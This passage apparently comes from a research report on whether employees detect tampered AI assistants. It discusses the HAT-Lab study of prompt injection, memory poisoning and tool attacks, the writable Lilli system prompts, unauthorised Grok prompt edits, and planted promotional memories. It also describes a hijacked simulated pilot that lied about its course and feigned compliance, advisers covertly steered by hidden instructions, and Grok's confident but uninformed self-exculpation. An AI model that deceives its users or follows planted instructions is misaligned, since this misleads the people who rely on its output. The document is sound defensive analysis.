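Research on apologies supports this. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues found that an intelligent agent rebuilt trust most effectively when its apology expressed regret and explained what had happened. Many chat assistants do both whenever a user corrects them, whether or not they have a name, so taking away the name would not remove this source of misplaced trust.

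An assistant's good apology may do no harm after an ordinary error, but after tampering it can lead the manager to stop investigating before anyone looks at the assistant's instructions.

People may react differently to harm once they know it was deliberate. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) examined how trust in human and robot partners is repaired after mistakes and after deliberate breaches. If deliberate breaches are harder to forgive, a manager might be slow to trust the assistant again, but only if they knew that the bad memo was the result of tampering and not an accident.

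### Gradual, deliberate change without feedback

The complacency result probably applies best to tampering, because people who have stopped looking closely at a steady system will miss its faults whatever caused them. The result does not depend on people trusting the system as a colleague, and employees who use a steady system for months have far longer to relax than people who spend 20 minutes in a simulator.

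Results about falling trust transfer less well, because people can lose trust only over errors they find out about. Participants with SAM learned the right answer every time, and those who bid for the diagram tool saw every failure. A finance manager may never learn that a payment was wrong. If the manager assumes that every memo without a known error was right, the assistant's apparent reliability is:

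apparent reliability = 1 − s(1 − R)

R is the assistant's true reliability, meaning the share of its memos that are right, and s is the share of wrong memos that the manager learns about. Suppose R falls from 98% to 90%.

| Share of errors the manager learns about | Apparent reliability before | Apparent reliability after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | 90% |
| Half | 99% | 95% |
| One in ten | 99.8% | 99% |
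| None | 100% | 100% |

If a manager hears about only one error in ten, a fivefold rise in the true error rate looks like a drop in reliability of less than one percentage point. If no errors come to light, employees have no reason to trust the assistant less, whether or not it has a human name. Trust resilience could matter only when staff notice some of the altered memos and have to decide what to make of them.

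Carter and colleagues predict that the effect of a human-like appearance will fade with experience, but this also depends on feedback. Staff who rarely learn whether the assistant was right gain little relevant experience. An initial advantage from a human-like appearance could therefore last much longer in an office than in a laboratory, although no experiment described here has tested this over months.

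Hapsari and colleagues reduced their agents' reliability to zero, which anyone who received the right answers would notice. Someone who tampers with an assistant has good reason to change far less. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 memos a month and gets about 20 wrong by accident. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by four or five from month to month. Three altered memos about one supplier would not stand out from that variation, even if every bad memo were eventually found.

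The errors in these experiments also had no purpose. SAM was always wrong in fog and always right in clear weather, so participants could learn when to doubt it. Tampering follows someone's interests, so a manager can find its pattern only by asking who gains from the bad memos. Managers who tolerate the assistant's mistakes as they would a colleague's could be slower to ask, because people who put an error down to carelessness have no reason to wonder who benefits.

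## Experiments in which the agent had been taken over

Two groups of researchers have had people work with an agent that was supposedly under an attacker's control. One group used a simulated drone with a hijacked pilot, and the other used AI assistants for nine office and everyday tasks. Both groups directly measured how often people noticed tampering, but neither compared a personified assistant with a plain one.

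### The hijacked pilot

The hijacking took place in the Arizona State University drone experiment that Cohen and colleagues analysed. A trained experimenter played a "synthetic" pilot for 22 two-person teams. In the last ten minutes of the final mission (the last twenty, according to Lematta's thesis *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (2019)), the pilot began flying towards enemy territory while denying that it was heading there. Cohen and colleagues add that if a teammate corrected the pilot, it might falsely claim to be complying.

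The navigator or the photographer had to notice the wrong course to overcome the attack, and then message "intelligence", a contact played by another experimenter, who would abort the mission. McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) that 41% of teams succeeded. That is nine of the 22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 61%. Success rates were higher for faults in the team's displays (65%) and for the pilot's ordinary failures, such as misunderstanding a message (64%).

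Most teams failed even though the researchers had made the attack unusually easy to recognise. During training, they had shown the navigator the enemy waypoint and said that the team should alert intelligence if the aircraft headed towards it. The team could also see that the aircraft was off course without relying on the pilot's word. To give its managers the same advantages, a finance department would have to tell them in advance which supplier the altered memos would favour and whom to call about them.

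The gap between 41% and 64% may also partly reflect tiredness, workload or lack of practice. The attack came at the end of a seven-hour session, in a mission with more targets than the earlier ones. Teams had repeatedly practised dealing with the other failures but faced the hijacking only once.

Teams counted toward the 41% only if they completed every step from checking to reporting, so the figure does not show at which step the other 13 teams failed. Some may have noticed something odd without reporting it. Lematta also counted the messages in each mission that differed from anything the team had sent before, excluding routine messages about targets. The average rose from 32 in the ninth mission to 45 in the tenth, which could be a reaction to the hijacking or to the heavier workload.

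*The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2018 conference paper, compares one team that coped well with one that coped badly. It finds that the better team communicated more effectively during every kind of failure, including the attack. The photographer in the weaker team may not have known anything was wrong, according to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019). Two teams are too few to show whether better communication helped.

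Earlier missions may also have taught teams the wrong response, because teams could fix the pilot's ordinary failures by repeating the correct information until the pilot acted on it. A team that mistook the hijacking for another misunderstanding would have kept correcting a pilot that gave false replies. A manager who asks the assistant Heath Ledger to redo an altered memo makes the same mistake.

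The published accounts differ on whether correcting the pilot could have worked. McNeese and colleagues and Lematta say that teams had to contact intelligence. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) describes persistent correction as the way to recover from the attack as well.

### Trust in the pilot

Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth. The hijacking may have contributed, but the pilot had also failed in ordinary ways in each of the six missions between the two surveys. McNeese and colleagues call the fall significant, although their test of the overall change between surveys gave p = .051, just above the usual .05 threshold.

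Participants trusted the pilot less than they trusted each other. When asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on a teammate, their answers averaged 4.18 for the pilot and 3.30 for their human partner. Most teams still failed to overcome the hijacking. This fits the surveys in which workers distrusted AI but used its output unchecked.

Nobody has shown whether teams that trusted the pilot more were worse at catching the hijacking. The 2021 analysis by Demir and colleagues linked trust in the pilot to recovery from its ordinary failures, but not to recovery from display faults. It left out the hijacking because that happened only once. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, suggests overtrust as one reason teams recovered less well from the pilot's ordinary failures than from display faults. It also suggests a simpler reason,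 that odd behaviour by the pilot is harder to recognise as a fault than missing information on a display.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, report that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than the others did. Poor results could easily have caused the low trust, though, and the researchers ranked teams on their photography as well as on the failures they overcame.

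Members of high-performing teams became less likely to say that chatting with the pilot felt like talking to a real person, and their average rating fell from 2.76 to 2.34. This does not establish that seeing the pilot as a machine helped them, because there were only five or six such teams and the statistical test did not show that the change differed between high-performing and other teams.

### When only the belief changed

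In an earlier experiment in the same simulator, the researchers varied whether the pilot's teammates believed the pilot was human. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* describes 20 teams of three ordinary participants, who flew five missions as navigator, photographer and pilot. In ten teams, the navigator and photographer knew that the pilot was another participant. In the other ten, the researchers told them that the pilot was a synthetic agent and kept the pilot out of sight. The pilot did not know they had been told this.

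Teams that believed the pilot was synthetic liked it more, reported a lower workload and gave it more suggestions. But they planned less and were less efficient at photographing targets. Their communication was also more rigid, with the same message patterns recurring more often. The researchers conclude that merely believing the pilot was not human made it harder for people to anticipate what their teammates needed.

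The result shows that a label can change how people work with a partner as well as how they rate it. But the teams that knew the pilot was human had also met the pilot and signed consent forms together, so some of the difference could come from having met. The experiment also compared a supposed machine with a known human, whereas an employer chooses between a plain machine and a personified one. Nobody hijacked the pilot, so the experiment did not test whether the label affects how well people notice tampering.

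### HAT-Lab: nine tampered assistants

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied tampering in tasks much closer to office work. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) and recruited 303 adults online. Each participant took on roles such as hiring manager and spent 20 to 25 minutes on three tasks with AI assistants. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and half used AI every day.

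Across the nine tasks, the assistants wrote cover letters, compared job candidates, prepared a medical report, assessed a programmer's code, searched the web, recommended software, made bookings, handled email and compared travel options. The researchers had arranged for all of them to go wrong:

- Five assistants were vulnerable through what they read. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions hidden in its reading material.
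- Three were vulnerable through what they remembered, which led to a harmful software recommendation and leaks of private information.
- One was vulnerable through a tool it used, and inflated the price of a travel option.

In trials beforehand, the tampering worked 98.9% of the time with the language model that the study used.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a single notice at the start, like a website's cookie banner. Others saw a small icon and reminder beside every answer. The rest had to acknowledge a dialog box before continuing when the assistant produced suspicious output. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's work.

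Participants noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time with a notice at the start, 20% with constant reminders, and 25% with interrupting alerts. Only 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alerts could describe how the tampering worked. Every group received a warning, but only 24% of people in the notice group saw theirs, so 8.6% is probably close to the rate without a warning.

The 8.6% may still overstate how often people noticed tampering, because the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing and some participants may have been thinking of an unrelated oddity. The 2.7% is too strict a measure for most workplaces, since a manager can hold a suspicious payment without knowing how the memo was altered. So with little or no warning, the tampering probably led people to recognise that something was wrong between 3% and 9% of the time.

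Even these rates may be slightly high. In the published questionnaire for the cover-letter task, the researchers ask whether anything seemed unusual and then, two questions later, reveal that one letter contained manipulated content. If participants saw that before they answered the questions about their other tasks, they had a strong hint to say yes.

### People or tasks?

Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but judging by their numbers, it must be a share of tasks. They say they assigned people at random to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but they report groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results tables. If the groups had been nearly equal, the overall rate of noticing would have been about 18%, the simple average of 8.6%, 20% and 25%. The published overall rate is 14.1%, which fits only the unequal groups.

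Three tasks per person gives the totals in the table below, and every published percentage then corresponds to a whole number of tasks.

| Warning | People | Tasks | Tasks where someone noticed | Rate among technical professionals | Rate among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every answer | 60 | 180 | 36 (20%) | 18.4% | 21.5% |
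| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 (25%) | 22.2% | 26.5% |

In this table, participants noticed something in a total of 128 tasks. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues say that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something. The two figures are consistent if each person had three chances and some noticed more than once. The rate per task is more useful for a firm, because an altered memo usually reaches one manager once.

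The unequal group sizes make the warnings harder to compare. If each person had an equal chance of getting each warning, random assignment would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. The researchers may have planned to test the notice on more people, or they may have added the other warnings later. If they added them later, the groups could have differed in other ways.

Reminders and alerts both did better than the notice by more than chance would easily explain. Alerts did 5 points better than reminders, but chance could explain that difference. With 180 tasks each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse to 14 points better, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person contributed three answers.

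### No untampered assistants

Every task in HAT-Lab involved tampering, so we don't know how often participants would have called an untampered answer unusual. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether warnings made people better at recognising tampering or just more likely to call any answer unusual.

If people who saw only the notice had called 3% of good answers unusual, and people who saw alerts had called 20% of them unusual, sensitivity (d′) would have been 0.52 with the notice and 0.17 with the alerts. Alerts would then have nearly tripled the rate of noticing while making people worse at telling altered answers from good ones. These false-alarm rates are invented, but the study does not rule them out.

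The rise in correct descriptions, from 2.7% to 17.2%, is better evidence that alerts helped, since nobody can describe the tampering just by being more suspicious. Even so, people who saw these alerts reported nothing unusual three-quarters of the time. The alerts also appeared when the output was suspicious, which showed participants where to look. To use such alerts, an employer would need software that could recognise the altered output, and it might then do better to block that output.

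The study also relied on what people said they had noticed. Li and colleagues write that over 92% of the attacks in the medical task "got through", but this means only that participants reported nothing odd. Someone might notice a strange result and use it anyway, or reject a tampered recommendation for an unrelated reason.

### Easy and hard checks

Alerts helped much more in some tasks than in others.

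| Task | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Comparing travel options | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A reader can quickly see that a cover letter looks wrong, but has to work through the details to find that a travel comparison is biased. This explanation is plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with alerts, so 15% is three people. They also did not measure how much effort each check took.

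If they are right, an alert about one of Heath Ledger's memos would help most when the manager could check the claim by opening a single invoice. It would help less if the memo gave a plausible but biased reason for preferring one supplier.

People were not vigilant even when a task was serious. Participants rated tampering with the medical report as the most severe kind, at 4.33 out of 5, but those who saw the notice detected the tampering only 7.3% of the time. They gave that rating after learning about the tampering, so it does not show how risky the task seemed while they were doing it.

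### Did expertise make people worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals detected manipulation less often than other people. The earlier table shows a slight difference in this direction under all three warnings. In the coding tasks with only the notice, professionals detected manipulation 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for everyone else.

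The researchers published no significance test for this comparison. A rough test that pools the three warnings gives a p-value of about .17, which would be higher if the test accounted for each person answering three times. In the coding tasks, 8.1% and 13.5% are consistent with three and five people out of 37, so the gap could have disappeared if a couple of answers had been different.

The analysis also defined expertise loosely. It included 119 professionals, the same as the number of participants who listed an information technology or technical job. A programmer in this group counted as an expert even when preparing a medical report. The researchers aimed the coding tasks at people with technical jobs or long coding experience, so the "others" in those tasks may have included skilled programmers.

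The proposed explanation is that experts focus on whether the assistant's work is good and assume nobody has interfered with how it produces that work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers seemed better than beginners at fixing silent defects. Both could be true, since skill helps people find faults in code but doesn't obviously help when sound code is based on an unsound recommendation. The present evidence supports only the conclusion that technical staff are not reliably better at noticing tampering.

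The difference by education was clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education (p = .003). Education was one of ten characteristics the researchers tested, and the difference has no established explanation.

### How people missed the tampering

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thought that led people to miss it:

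- They concentrated on finishing the task and gave no thought to security.
- They checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
- They knew about the risks but found the assistant too useful to worry.
- They took a security warning as a sign that the system was well made.
- They assumed that an assistant that performed well must also be safe.
- They became less careful after good experiences. One teacher had thought AI needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine".

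The second and last patterns closely resemble the complacency that follows reliable performance. Here they appeared within a single short session. Someone had tampered with all of the assistants' work, but it was still sound enough to reassure people.

Li and colleagues also propose that the patterns build on one another, starting when people discover how useful the assistant is and ending when they stop using their own judgement. They support this sequence with quotations from different people. They did not follow any one person through it, and they do not report how common each pattern was.

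None of the six requires the assistant to seem human, and a manager could fall into all of them with a tool called "invoice matching". A persona might strengthen some of them, for instance if good performance were more reassuring from a friendly assistant, but HAT-Lab did not test this.

### Trust, confidence and checking habits

Before the tasks, 76% of participants said they often checked AI output, and 75% felt confident that they could spot problems with it. Neither answer did much to predict who would notice something wrong, so an employer cannot find its best reviewers by asking who checks carefully. People who said they often checked noticed something 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the rest. Confident people noticed something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for less confident people.

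The results for trust are less consistent, which matters because many arguments about personification assume that trust makes people less alert. In one comparison, people who noticed something had lower initial trust in AI than those who did not (averages of 3.68 and 3.96 out of 5). In another, people noticed 8.2% of the time if their initial trust was low and 8.3% if it was high. These rates are close to those for the notice group alone, so the two comparisons may cover different people.

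Some of the reported statistics also conflict. The p-value for the difference in initial trust is .021 in the text but .007 in the table. The p-value for the difference in how often people said they checked is .045 in the text but .054 in the table, so that difference is significant only in the text.

Trust during the task looked like a much stronger predictor. People who had little trust in the assistant's answer noticed something 23% of the time, compared with 7% for other people. But participants rated their trust after seeing the answer, and anyone who had noticed something strange would have trusted it less. The same problem affects the finding that people who relied on their own judgement noticed more. They noticed something in about 20% of tasks, compared with about 11% for other people (calculated from the published figures), but some may have turned to their own judgement because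 an answer looked wrong.

### Warnings that reassured people

Participants who missed the tampering often said afterwards that their trust in AI had risen, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that people can read a warning as proof that the system is protecting them.

Another explanation is that these people had just spent 20 to 25 minutes with assistants that seemed to work well. Any smooth session might raise trust, with or without warnings. A group using untampered assistants would have helped separate the two explanations.

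In the alert group, people who missed the tampering also rated the session as more pleasant than those who noticed it, with averages of 4.59 and 3.96 out of 5. Li and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that people value a useful interruption, but the ratings were higher among people for whom the alerts had failed. Staff satisfaction would therefore be a poor way for a firm to judge its warnings.

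### A baseline without a persona

HAT-Lab gives the best available baseline for how often people notice a compromised assistant at work, but it does not measure the effect of a persona. The researchers gave the assistants functional names, such as MailAgent and DoctorAgent, and did not vary how human the assistants seemed. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that a conversational style leads people to apply social rules of trust to an agent, but they did not test this.

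The low baseline limits how much further a persona could reduce noticing. At firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, the ALEX-3 description lowered the share of ordinary errors that managers caught by about 19%. If a persona lowered the share of altered outputs that people notice by the same proportion, that share would fall from 8.6% to about 7%, and both rates are poor for a firm that depends on its staff to catch tampering.

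A persona might matter more after an employee has noticed a problem and has to decide whether it is a harmless slip, whether to accept the assistant's explanation and whether to tell anyone. HAT-Lab did not measure those decisions, and the drone experiment measured them only as part of a single pass-or-fail result. Every team in that experiment also had the same kind of "synthetic" pilot.

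## McKinsey's Lilli and other assistants whose behaviour could be altered

The consulting firm McKinsey has an in-house AI assistant called Lilli, which staff use to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. In March 2026, a security company reported that an outsider could have rewritten the instructions that guide Lilli's answers. There are no reports that anyone did, so the case is not evidence of how staff would have reacted.

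### What CodeWall reported and what McKinsey confirmed

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, McKinsey built Lilli for more than 43,000 employees. Over 70% of the firm has adopted it, and staff send it more than 500,000 prompts a month. McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 and named it after the first professional woman it hired, in 1945. But the published accounts mention no job title or manager for Lilli, and McKinsey calls it a "tool", so it is much less personified than Heath Ledger, the accounts payable agent.

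CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, says that on 28 February 2026 its AI agent got into Lilli's main database within two hours and could read and change the contents. The database held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker with the same access could have rewritten them. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompts.

The number of prompts at risk is less certain than later accounts suggest. CodeWall's count of 95 "configs" across 12 types of model includes both system prompts and other settings, but Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes all 95 as writable system prompts.

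In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability in Lilli and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, which an outside forensics firm supported, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. McKinsey did not mention the prompts, so it has neither confirmed nor denied that an outsider could have changed them.

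CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had proofread and amended his post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, he probably did not invent the main claims, but McKinsey did not necessarily endorse everything in the post.

Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, considers the break-in credible and the risk to the prompts real. But in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, he points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that it blurred the difference between what its agent could have reached and what it opened. In the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey says that McKinsey stored the files separately and they were "never at risk". Price, who the newspaper reported is CodeWall's only employee, has an obvious interest in making the discovery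 sound dramatic.

### The claim that nobody would have noticed

CodeWall says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" and that "nobody notices until the damage is done". Only the second claim is about people. Kiledjian thinks the first, about computer records, is too absolute, because it depends on whether a firm logs changes to its database, keeps old versions of its settings and looks for unusual activity.

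The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* combines the two claims, saying that nobody would have noticed because modified prompts don't leave traditional traces. But a consultant could notice a strange answer without seeing a log. Wharton's commentary also asserts that consultants would have kept trusting Lilli without realising that someone had altered it. Nobody has tested this on McKinsey's staff.

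CodeWall argues that consultants would trust the output because it came from their own firm's tool. That is trust in the employer rather than in a persona. If the argument is right, it applies equally to an assistant called "research search" and one called Lilli.

McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack in early 2025 that Lilli's answers included citations to the underlying documents. A consultant who opened a cited document could have noticed if it contradicted the answer. However, CodeWall says the prompts also controlled how Lilli cited its sources. An answer can also cite a real document accurately while leaving out a more important one.

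Two experiments published in autumn 2026 suggest that people often go along with a subtle change to an AI's instructions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

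Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about that recommendation, but the direct effect of this preference was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance (p = .069).

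According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the analysts used Claude Code, so the company was testing its own product. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the hidden preference came from the system prompt, which makes the study a fairly close parallel to an altered Lilli. Lasser also calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on tasks that matter more to them. The bigger difference from a bad memo is that both options were reasonable, so the analysts had no fault to find and were not necessarily careless in following the agent.

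Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports on the other experiment, in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult an AI about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. Those advisers raised the odds that people preferred that option roughly five- to eightfold.

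In the financial scenarios, 87% of people called one of these advisers helpful and 79% said the same of the other, which also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Some people seem to have sensed that the advice was poor, but calling an adviser unhelpful does not show that they suspected a hidden instruction. The participants also had no earlier, honest version of the adviser to compare it with, whereas Lilli's users would have had one.

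Neither experiment varied how human the AI seemed, but both make it plausible that most consultants would have missed a subtle change to Lilli. CodeWall claims that no one would have noticed, which is far less likely in a firm with tens of thousands of staff.

### The chance that someone notices and reports it

Suppose n employees each see one altered answer. Each has a chance p of noticing something wrong, and anyone who notices has a chance r of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one report is:

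1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

Setting r to 1 gives the chance that at least one person notices. For p, the best available figure is 8.6%, the rate at which people in the HAT-Lab experiment noticed tampering when given only a notice at the start. With 30 employees, the chance that at least one notices is 93%. If only one in ten of those who notice reports it, the chance of a report is 23%.

Personification might lower p. At firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, describing the author as an AI employee reduced managers' F1 by about 16%. Cutting p by the same proportion gives about 89% and 20%.

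| Employees exposed | Someone notices | Someone reports it | Someone notices, if p is 16% lower | Someone reports it, if p is 16% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 59% | 8% | 53% | 7% |
| 30 | 93% | 23% | 89% | 20% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 89% |

With these figures, personification changes either chance by at most about 7 percentage points, however many people see the altered answers. If very few see them, the tampering will probably go unreported whatever the assistant is called, and if hundreds do, someone will almost certainly notice. The reporting rate matters more. If two in ten people reported what they noticed instead of one in ten, the chance of at least one report among 30 employees would rise from 23% to 41%.

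The one-in-ten reporting rate is made up, because HAT-Lab did not measure reporting. HAT-Lab did measure the 8.6% on tampering, but by the looser of its two measures. By the stricter one, only 2.7% could describe the tampering. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 30 employees notices falls to 56%, and the chance of a report falls to 8%.

The evidence for the 16% is weaker because it comes from ordinary errors that a small subgroup of managers missed. Applying it to tampering assumes that a job title affects checking for errors and checking for tampering equally. Using the 19% fall in recall instead of the fall in F1 gives nearly the same results, 89% and 19%.

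The most doubtful assumption is that employees notice alterations independently of one another. Colleagues have similar training, similar deadlines and the same reasons to trust their firm's assistant. Some alterations are also much harder to spot than others, so if one person misses a change, the next probably will too. Suppose half of all alterations are undetectable and each employee notices the other half 17.2% of the time. The average detection rate is still 8.6%, but the chance that at least one of 30 employees notices an alteration falls from 93% to about 50%.

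Even a report of manipulated output may achieve nothing if it looks like other complaints. If Lilli's users complained about one ordinary answer in a thousand, the firm would receive about 500 complaints a month. One more, from a consultant who thought Lilli's answers oddly favoured a particular supplier, could easily be filed as an ordinary error.

### Changes seen by everyone and changes aimed at one person

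About 30,000 McKinsey employees use Lilli, if CodeWall's figures are right. If an alteration affected everyone's answers and each person had an 8.6% chance of noticing, about 2,600 people would notice and 260 would report it. Even if these estimates were ten times too high, the firm would receive 26 reports. CodeWall's claim that nobody notices is very hard to believe for an alteration this widespread, unless the change was too subtle for anyone to recognise.

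If an alteration targets only one partner, the same assumptions give a 91% chance that the partner misses it and a 99% chance that nobody reports it. The partner also can't discover the problem by comparing answers with colleagues, because theirs are normal.

A change to a shared prompt can be almost as narrow if it affects answers on only one subject. Suppose 50 of Lilli's 500,000 monthly prompts concern that subject. About four people a month would notice something, but the first report would take more than two months, on average, to reach the firm. By then, staff would have received over 100 altered answers. If the change affected every prompt, the first report would probably arrive the same day.

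CodeWall also says its agent found 384,000 AI assistants on the platform, several for every user account. If many of them have their own instructions and only one or two regular users, tampering with one of these would expose very few people to manipulated output.

### The change to Grok that everyone could see

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In May 2025, it began telling people about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. xAI later said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* gives the company's full statement, which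 does not name the person responsible.

Users noticed the same day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok replied about white genocide. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, these replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI did not explain them until late Thursday, nearly two days after the change.

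Golbeck told Newsday (2025) that the replies made nearly identical points whatever people asked, which suggested that someone had "hard-coded" them. Golbeck also thought that whoever did it had mistakenly made the response come up far more often than intended. If so, people noticed the change because it was badly made. The same instruction might have lasted much longer if it had affected only questions about South Africa.

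Grok's odd answers were also easier to notice, both singly and as a pattern, because it posts its replies publicly on X, and journalists and others shared screenshots of the strangest ones. Staff who use a workplace assistant usually see only their own conversations, so a consultant who received one irrelevant paragraph might take it for a glitch, without knowing that 50 colleagues had received the same one.

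Grok is a personified assistant, with a name and a cheeky manner, but people still noticed when it answered a baseball question with South African politics. This is little evidence that personification is harmless at work, because almost anyone would notice such an irrelevant answer. Grok's users were also members of the public, many of whom had no reason to protect xAI or keep quiet.

Its manner did affect how it talked about the incident. When a user asked whether it was in trouble, Grok blamed a "rogue employee" and added, "I didn't do anything". When a journalist asked whether the rogue employee was Musk, Grok replied that it highly doubted it. There is no sign that Grok had any information beyond what xAI had published. A manager who asks a personable assistant about a strange memo may get an explanation that is just as confident and no more reliable.

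### A subtler change to the same chatbot

Three months earlier, an xAI employee had added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several X users pointed out the new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI kept public. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the company reversed the change immediately after that, and that the employee had thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation.

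People who read only the answers could easily have missed this change. An answer that leaves out some sources can look complete, and a reader would have to know about the missing sources to see that anything was wrong. The same is true of a memo from Heath Ledger that never mentions a duplicate invoice. Some users may have looked at the prompt because an answer made them suspicious, but the evidence they pointed to was the prompt itself.

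Nolan describes the censorship as brief but does not say exactly how long it lasted. Employees who can't read their assistant's system prompt could not have caught the change this way, however alert they were, and would have had only the answers as evidence.

### Planted memories

Many assistants store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant promotional instructions in these memories, for example to make an assistant treat a company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security supplier.

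Each successful attempt would be tampering, but Microsoft counted only attempts. It said their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It did not say how many memories the attempts altered or how long the changes lasted.

Microsoft's researchers found the attempts by reviewing links in email traffic, without relying on users to notice biased recommendations. The researchers could see that unrelated companies were using similar wording, which no single user could have seen.

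A planted memory affects one person's assistant, so the first row of the earlier table applies. A company might plant the same memory in thousands of assistants, but each user would still see only their own answers. Among so many users, some would probably notice, though each might regard the recommendation as a quirk of their own assistant.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one because of a memory planted weeks earlier, and the company commits millions to it. Microsoft does not describe this happening to a real customer. It also says users might not realise that someone had altered their assistant. This is plausible, but it is Microsoft's judgement rather than a measured result.

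Users can look at their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, so they have a better chance of noticing manipulation than staff who can't see a system prompt. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. The references may help if the user opens them, but the planted memory can also influence the explanation.

### Which cases become known

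| Case | Did altered answers reach users? | Who noticed | How | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes | Users of X | Irrelevant answers | The same day |
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes, according to xAI | Users of X | They read the system prompt | Not published |
| Planted memories, 2026 | Not reported | Microsoft's researchers | They reviewed links in emails | Not published |
| Lilli, 2026 | None reported | CodeWall | Its AI agent found the weakness | After more than two years of use |

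The May 2025 case is the only one in which people clearly caught the tampering from the answers alone, and those answers were absurd. People discover and report the conspicuous cases, so the known cases don't show that most tampering is absurd.

This bias could be large. If, for example, people discovered nine out of 10 conspicuous alterations and three out of 90 subtle ones, three-quarters of the known cases would be conspicuous, although nine-tenths of all the alterations were subtle. Someone who studied only the known cases would greatly overestimate how often people catch tampering.

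Public records of AI incidents have the same weakness. The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically collects cases from news reports, so it misses alterations that nobody discovers. *Incident 1412*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Lilli, relies on a single report, CodeWall's own post. CodeWall had a commercial reason to publish what it found, but someone who had secretly used the same vulnerability would have had good reason to keep quiet.

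Records can also make a case look more settled than it is. McKinsey said its investigation had found no evidence of access to client data, but OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*, a machine-written entry, states as fact that "no client data was compromised".

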